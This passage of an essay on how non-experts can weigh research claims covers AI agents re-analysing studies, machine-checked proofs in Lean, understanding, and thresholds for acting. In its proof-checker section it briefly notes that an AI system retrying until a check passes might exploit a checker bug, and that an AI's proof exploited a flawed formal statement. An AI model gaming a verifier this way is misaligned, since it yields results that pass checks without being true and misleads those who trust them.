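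Much of the remaining variation comes from what the researchers counted. Apart from the impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that had come out identically three times when people ran the code. Xu and Yang's rate is 94 per cent, or 62 per cent if papers without usable files count as failures. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these studies, so agents should now make fewer mistakes of their own, but they still won't be able to recover data that nobody kept.

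### Trying alternatives and collecting new data

If the researchers released the patients' records, an agent could look at all eight outcomes in the invented trial and try different ways of analysing them. That could expose some of the 240 null results that researchers reported as positive. Suppose the agent objects to half of those 240 reports, and wrongly objects to a tenth of the 200 reports from properly analysed trials. The 440 reports then divide as follows.

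| | Treatment works | Treatment doesn't work | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent raises no objection | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| Agent raises an objection | 22 | 118 | 16% |

Either answer would be useful to the reader, whose estimate started at 39 per cent. Even an agent that caught every misreported trial and never raised a false alarm could lift that estimate only to 80 per cent, the figure for an unbiased trial.

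In this example, 120 of the 140 objections are sound. The cancer study suggests that the share of sound objections can be far lower. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used agents running on several models to change the analysis behind 579 findings that the first agent had fully reproduced. The agents flagged a possibly serious problem with 55 of them, or 9.5 per cent. A member of the research team with medical expertise examined ten of the flagged cases. Nine of the objections were unsound, and one needed further review.

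One of the nine concerned survival from bone cancer. The original paper found no significant improvement in the 2000s or 2010s. An agent replaced the registry's own category for bone cancers with codes for tumour location, which added 3,974 records and made both improvements significant. A model gave this objection the highest possible score for importance. The expert judged the new definition worse than the old one because the added records changed which diseases the study covered. An outsider would have seen a reversed conclusion and a top score, but could not have known that the objection was poor.

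This can happen because, when a set of papers contains few serious faults, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false objections than true ones. Asking another agent helps somewhat, since 41 of the 55 findings were flagged by only one of the six agents. But agents can share a mistake, so an objection they agree on may still be wrong. The outsider still needs a specialist to judge it, although judging one precise objection takes a specialist much less time than reviewing a paper.

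Someone who dislikes a result can also misuse an AI agent by having it try hundreds of analyses and then publicising only the one that reverses the result. An outsider who hears of such a reversal should ask how many analyses the critic tried and how many of them did not reverse the result.

Collecting new data is the hardest job to delegate. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and requires them to find the new data themselves. This can work where somebody has already collected suitable data, such as a later round of the same survey. It doesn't work for the invented treatment, because nobody has given it to a second group of patients, and an agent can't do that.

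An outsider can therefore leave almost all of a rerun to an AI agent if the files are available, and most of a rebuild if the paper is clear. The agent can also try alternative analyses, but someone else must judge the results. The outsider still depends on other researchers to run a new trial.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematical proofs need no data, so an outsider can delegate more of the checking. A machine-checked proof is one that a person or an AI system has written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. Many recent ones are written in Lean.

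A very small proof shows the idea. Build the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly applying S, which means "the next number", so that 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Define addition by two rules:

- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is then

1. S(S(0)) + S(S(0)) = S(S(S(0)) + S(0)), by the rule for S;
2. S(S(S(0)) + S(0)) = S(S(S(S(0)) + 0)), by the rule for S again;
3. S(S(S(S(0)) + 0)) = S(S(S(S(0)))), by the rule for 0.

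A program can check each line of a formal proof by matching symbols against the rules. Lean's proofs may run to millions of lines, but a small core program called the kernel checks them in a similar way. The reader of a clinical trial has to ask whether the researchers were competent and honest, but a formal proof has to pass the same check no matter who or what wrote it.

Until recently, formal proofs of major results were rare because they took so much labour. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, recalls that Tom Hales wanted one to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, and that Peter Scholze wanted one to convince himself about a theorem of his own. Such projects needed teams of volunteers. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and supposes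 that a research page takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page proof about fluid flow would have taken 166 × 40 × 20, or 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI checked it in Lean in 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since the 17 hours are elapsed time and the factor of 20 is a guess, but the drop is very large either way.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

The program that checks a proof may itself have a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem in only a few lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one. An author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI system that keeps trying things until something passes the check might find one. Rerunning the proof in a repaired version of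 Lean, or in an independently written checker, guards against this. An outsider can do some of this, because checking a published Lean project may take only two commands once Lean is installed.

The axioms, which are the statements a proof may use without proving them, also need checking. Lean has three standard axioms that mathematicians widely accept, but an author can add more. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states a famous theorem about symmetry in Lean and openly leaves out the proof, using in its place an axiom that counts as a proof of anything. Lean's acceptance of that file is therefore no evidence that the theorem is true.

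Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so extra axioms are easy to find. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof relies only on the three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) says that an extra axiom may be reasonable when it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

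Outsiders will find it hardest to check whether the formal statement matches the headline claim. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Baez explains that the proof relied on an error in the formal version of the problem. The proof was valid but didn't answer Erdős's question. Rute mentions another trap, which is to put inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. For example, a checker will accept a proof that 1 equals 2 if the theorem assumes a whole number that is both even and odd, because anything follows from a contradiction.

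If a mistake in the statement makes the theorem false, the attempt to prove it will fail because no valid proof exists, but if the mistake makes the theorem easier, the proof will succeed and nobody may notice. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject therefore has to read the statement and all the definitions it uses, which is far less to read than the proof.

The 2026 proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, show how much one condition can matter. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about these equations, one of those for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Quanta Magazine summarised the result by saying that the equations can sometimes "blow up", which means that the flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It added that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in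 the proof. But the September theorem concerns a fluid on which a smooth outside force acts, as *Live Science* explained that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

The September proof showed that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force, which is enough to solve the official prize problem. Many people would take the summary to mean that a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, which the September proof didn't establish. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that on 20 November, with heavy use of AI and again with a version for Lean, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Their theorem is stronger because a force of zero is a special case of a smooth force, while a proof that needs a force doesn't show what happens without one.

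Someone who concluded from the proof in September that an undisturbed fluid can blow up was right, but the conclusion wasn't justified until November. A proof checker couldn't have caught this mistake, because Lean verified the theorem, which includes a force, and didn't check the headline. Neither theorem implies that real water can reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and water consists of molecules.

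### Errors in published proofs

Formalising an old proof can reveal mistakes that specialists missed. The theorem that van Doorn stated classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* reported in 1985 that the proof was 15,000 pages long. Few people could have checked even a large part of it, so mathematicians who used the theorem were in much the same position as Hardwig's physicists.

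In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the theorem's proof. Dozens of AI agents had produced it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem still held, and mathematicians had been right to rely on it. An error in a proof may need only a small repair, so an outsider who hears of one shouldn't conclude that the theorem is false.

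According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), the same company's system also flagged a gap in a 1976 proof by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked his colleagues about the gap, and they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew about it. Despite the headline, the specialists hardly seemed troubled. As with the agents' objections to the cancer papers, an outsider needs someone in the field to say how much a gap found by a program matters.

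### Whether a computer's proof gives knowledge

Philosophers began to argue about computer proofs long before Lean. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, far too many for anyone to work through by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians can ordinarily go through a proof and see for themselves that each step follows, but here they had to accept a crucial step because of a computer's output. Tymoczko compared this to relying on an experiment. He concluded that people know the theorem partly from experience, as they know facts in physics, whereas philosophers had usually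 held that reason alone could establish mathematical truths.

Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He thinks his principle of default trust doesn't rest on experience, and he extended it to computers because their intelligible output also indicates a rational source. On his view, reading the screen only lets us receive the statement, just as memory only lets us keep hold of the first page of a long proof, and neither is part of the justification.

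Burge's view faces the difficulty Graham raised about testimony, since being entitled to believe a source doesn't make it reliable. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was intelligible, and Lean accepted it. Burge can answer that news of the bug removes the entitlement, while Tymoczko would say it weakens the experimental evidence. Both would advise checking which version of Lean the author used, so an outsider doesn't need to settle their dispute before deciding whether to believe a theorem.

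Proof checkers also address part of Tymoczko's concern. Thousands of people use Lean on all kinds of proofs, so a fault in it is more likely to be found than one in Appel and Haken's programs, which were used for a single proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a general proof checker could verify.

Outsiders could never check long proofs themselves. They believed the theorems because mathematicians vouched for them, which is empirical evidence about people. With a machine-checked proof, they rely much less on whether a few referees stayed attentive through thousands of pages, and instead rely on a program that anyone can rerun and on specialists who have read the statement being proved.

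## Match the conclusion to the grounds and the stakes

An outsider who learns that Lean has verified a theorem may have excellent grounds for believing it and still have no idea why it is true. Believing a claim and understanding why it is true are different conclusions that need different grounds. The table lists five conclusions an outsider might state about research and whether the reader of the invented trial can state each one.

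| Conclusion | What it requires | The invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| This study reports that the treatment works | having read the report, or a reliable account of it | yes |
| Experts in the field accept that it works | evidence of what most of them think, such as a survey or a review | no, because the reader has asked only two specialists, who disagree |
| It probably works | a probability above 50%, given everything the reader has learned | no after one trial (39%), yes after a successful replication (91%) |
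| I know that it works | the treatment does work, and the reader's grounds are good enough for knowledge | no after one trial, doubtful after two |
| I understand why it works | the treatment does work, and the reader grasps how | no |

An outsider can be right that a field accepts a theory but wrong to conclude that the theory is true. Someone who said in 1975 that doctors accepted the acid theory of ulcers was right, though the theory was false.

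People often move from one conclusion to another by leaving words out. "The trial found that treated patients did better" becomes "the treatment works". Language models also tend to make this change in summaries. Even a reader who is certain of the first claim should give the second only a 39 per cent chance of being true. Similarly, "the specialist I asked believes it" becomes "experts believe it".

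It is harder to judge when an outsider can say "I know" rather than "probably". Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize. Your ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, but many philosophers deny that you know before the draw that it will lose. Most people would say they knew their ticket had lost once they had read the winning number in a newspaper, even though newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. If both reactions are right, a high probability isn't enough for knowledge. An outsider can usually avoid the problem by saying how probable the claim is, which also tells the listener more.

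Cautious people can make the opposite mistake of dismissing the trial as worthless because nobody has established that the treatment works. The trial nearly doubled the reader's estimate of the probability that it works, from 20 to 39 per cent.

### What understanding adds

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so means grasping how it depends on the reasons for it. She says of moral questions that even knowing the reasons is not the same as appreciating them (quoted in Matheson 2022, *Why Think for Yourself?*). Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* lists abilities that Hills and others associate with this grasp: following and giving explanations, drawing conclusions about similar cases, and saying what would have happened if things had been different.

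Suppose a specialist tells the reader that the treatment works by blocking an enzyme that causes inflammation. The reader can now repeat this, but a reader who understood it could also work out whether the treatment should help a patient whose inflammation has another cause, or who already takes a different drug that blocks the same enzyme.

These abilities don't guarantee that the explanation is true. A doctor in 1975 could have answered many such questions about how acid caused ulcers. Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding doesn't always require truth, but nobody can understand why a treatment works if it doesn't work. The reader therefore needs to find out whether the treatment works before relying heavily on an explanation of how it works.

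Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can pass understanding from one person to another. Zagzebski thinks a good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a pupil may come to understand. Duncan Pritchard imagines a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

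*Testifying Understanding* replies that testimony can provide understanding directly when the matter is easy, for everyone or for a particular listener. For example, a baseball pitcher may deliberately let a strong batter go to first base. A spectator who knows the game but not the players could understand why as soon as someone says the next batter is weak.

Hazlett adds that people can explain things by making comparisons and taking questions, as well as by stating causes. Alfred Hitchcock, for example, reportedly illustrated suspense with a scene in which a bomb under a table doesn't go off, and contrasted it with one in which the bomb does, which is only a surprise. Hills thinks the abilities needed for understanding come from practice, but Hazlett answers that people can gain some abilities just by listening. Cooks who hear the chef Jacques Pépin's method for judging a steak, for example,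 can use it the first time. They compare the steak with the muscle below the thumb, which gets firmer as the thumb touches each finger in turn.

Hazlett seems right that testimony can sometimes provide understanding. But how easily listeners understand something depends on what they already know, and outsiders lack much of the relevant background. An immunologist might need only a single sentence about the enzyme, while the reader would need a long conversation and might still understand only part of it.

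Understanding also helps people respond to new evidence. In one of Matheson's examples, Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then hears that researchers have found serious flaws in a set of studies, but he can't tell whether his source relied on them. Someone who had looked into the evidence could tell. Bill could avoid this particular problem with less effort, though, by asking his source which studies the claim is based on.

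Matheson thinks that even a failed attempt to understand can teach an outsider what the possible answers are and what people say for and against them. But Matheson doesn't think this entitles outsiders to overrule experts. An outsider whose own conclusion conflicts with the experts' isn't justified in believing it. Levy similarly recommends inquiring to understand, but not to settle who is right.

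### Why a clear explanation can mislead

Understanding something puzzling often comes with a feeling that everything fits together. In Hazlett's example, a driver whose car is straining suddenly realises that the parking brake is on. He argues that the feeling is a result of understanding, not part of it. The driver can test the idea by releasing the brake. An outsider who gets the same feeling from an account of an enzyme has no such test, and a false account may fit together just as well.

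Experiments suggest that simple explanations make people overrate their own judgment. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study of 73 people in Germany by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, people trusted their own judgment more after reading articles written for the public than after reading those written for experts, and felt less need to consult someone who knew more. The researchers suggest that a simplified article may leave readers feeling they have a fairly complete picture.

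A later study at the University of Cologne found a similar effect with video summaries of research. People understood the simpler videos better, found them more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate the study themselves. But understanding what a study claims isn't enough to judge whether to believe it. A simple summary may not mention that patients were excluded or outcomes dropped, so viewers see fewer reasons to doubt the result. Chatbots will simplify any paper on request, so they may have the same effect, although neither experiment tested them.

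You can test whether you are assessing an explanation of why a treatment works, or only following it, by asking for an equally simple explanation of why it wouldn't work. If you find both convincing, your conviction is weak evidence for either.

### When to act

The reader may have to decide whether to take the treatment before anyone knows whether it works. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of skating on a frozen lake, where you can be more or less confident that the ice will hold, but you can't fall in only part of the way if it breaks. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision to act or not.

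To find the threshold, let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let B be what you gain by acting if it is true, and C what you lose by acting if it is false, both compared with not acting. The expected gain, which is the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, is

pB − (1 − p)C.

Acting is better than not acting if this is more than zero, which means that

- pB > (1 − p)C;
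- pB + pC > C;
- p > C/(B + C).

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule for doctors who are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. The two formulas are the same if H = C.

Suppose taking the invented treatment means giving up an established one, so that the harm if it fails is four times the benefit if it works. The threshold is then 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. If the patient has no other treatment to give up and the side effects are mild, the benefit might instead be four times the harm, and the threshold would be 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent.

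| What the reader has | Probability that it works | Threshold of 80% | Threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first trial only | 39% | decline | take it |
| a chatbot's word that a replication succeeded | 78% | decline | take it |
| the second report, which confirms the success | 91% | take it | take it |

Doctors' thresholds for treatment also vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy.

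A reader with a threshold of 20 per cent can therefore reasonably take the treatment after one trial while believing that it probably doesn't work. If the threshold is 80 per cent, a reader can believe the chatbot's report and think the treatment probably works, but still decline it.

Pauker and Kassirer's rule is for someone who can't get more information, but the reader can open the second team's report. The formula for expected gain gives the value of doing so. In this example, the smaller of B and C is 1 and the larger is 4. The chatbot has reported a success, so there is an 83 per cent chance that the replication really succeeded.

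- **If the threshold is 80 per cent,** the reader would otherwise decline and gain nothing. A confirmed success makes the treatment worth 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 4 = 0.55, so opening the report is worth 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46.
- **If the threshold is 20 per cent,** the reader would otherwise take the treatment. Opening the report helps only if the replication failed, when it saves 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 4 = 0.40. That is worth 0.17 × 0.40, or about 0.07.

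Checking is more than six times as valuable to the reader with the higher threshold, because it is much more likely to change that reader's decision.

B and C are estimates too. In the social-science replications, the typical effect was less than half as large as in the original studies. If the invented treatment's benefit were half what the reader expected, C would be eight times B and the threshold would rise from 80 to 89 per cent, which 91 per cent barely exceeds. The threshold would rise by the same amount for a patient who minded the losses twice as much. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original model didn't explicitly account for such preferences, and they add a weight for them. They also say that clinicians haven't used the model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from the ones they apply in practice.

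### Whether the stakes affect what to accept

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the stakes matter even when a scientist is only deciding whether to accept a claim. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, and evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concludes that scientists have to make ethical judgments to do science.

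He sees such a judgment in the choice of a significance level, which researchers often set at 5 per cent. When researchers announce that a trial succeeded, they have already applied a standard that they didn't choose with this reader's stakes in mind. At a 5 per cent level, more than one accepted claim in 20 can be false. For treatments like the invented one, one in five was false even without bias.

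Jeffrey draws the opposite conclusion from Rudner's premise about stakes. He thinks scientists should report how probable a claim is and let the people who use it make their own decisions. Suppose that tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. This may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim on behalf of both will serve one of them badly. Even the doctor's stricter standard would be too strict for the vet.

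Rudner had answered this in advance by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey replies that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others, but he counts Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admits that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and that physics books state Maxwell's equations without giving a probability for them. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

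Jeffrey's advice seems better for the reader of the trial, because the researchers can't know what each patient stands to gain or lose. But Rudner's objection applies to the 39 per cent figure, which is based on the assumption that researchers turn 30 per cent of null results into favourable ones. Somebody had to choose the 30 per cent, and a person who feared a useless treatment might have chosen a higher number.

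The reader can deal with this by trying several values for the bias. As the assumed bias rises from zero to 50 per cent, the estimate falls from 80 to 30 per cent. A reader with a threshold of 20 per cent should take the treatment whichever figure is right. For a reader with a threshold of 80 per cent, the first trial is never enough, since even an unbiased trial only just reaches it. Only someone whose threshold lies between 30 and 80 per cent has to decide how much bias to assume.

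### Declining to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for it, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. This went on for several more rounds.

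It ended when Alexander read other writers with unorthodox theories of ancient history. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. If one writer traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis and another to a shift in the earth's orbit, at least one had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. He calls this habit epistemic learned helplessness. When someone gives him a good argument for a strange theory in such a field, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

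Alexander defends the habit with an argument from probability. If arguments for false theories convince you as often as arguments for true ones, being convinced shouldn't change your estimate of whether a theory is true. Suppose that one in 100 theories that contradict the archaeologists is true. If you find 90 per cent of arguments convincing, whether the theory is true or false, a convincing argument leaves the probability at 1 per cent. If you find only 60 per cent of the arguments for false theories convincing, the probability rises to about 1.5 per cent. Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. His reasoning doesn't support going that far, since keeping an estimate of 1 per cent means admitting a 1 per cent chance.

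Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He reserves the habit mainly for unfamiliar fields where arguments are notoriously deceptive, though he thinks less educated people are right to use it more widely. He sees a similar habit in doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until many more studies and reviews have confirmed them.

The same caution applies to arguments about the stakes. Alexander mentions a man who accepted fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite cost. The threshold C/(B + C) falls towards zero as B grows, so someone who can't persuade you that a treatment is likely to work may still persuade you to buy it by exaggerating its benefit. If you believe the benefit would be 999 times the cost, a one-in-1,000 chance of success reaches the threshold. Claims about the size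 of the benefit therefore need evidence too.

But learned helplessness protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Someone brought up to believe that the earth is a few thousand years old could agree that every geologist's argument made sense and never change their mind. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He also concedes that people without learned helplessness, though more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

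The habit does less damage if you apply it to your own side too. If you can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field, the arguments that persuaded you of your own view don't count for much either. You then have to rely on evidence about people, such as their track records and whether they agree, which is how Alexander came to side with the archaeologists. This doesn't help people who judge authorities by standards those authorities taught them, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

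An outsider can sometimes rely on results when arguments don't help. A reader who ignores every argument about how the invented treatment works can still raise their confidence in it from 39 to 91 per cent when a second trial succeeds. But results can come slowly, and an outsider who waited for them would have kept believing the acid theory of ulcers for years after Marshall had good reasons to reject it.
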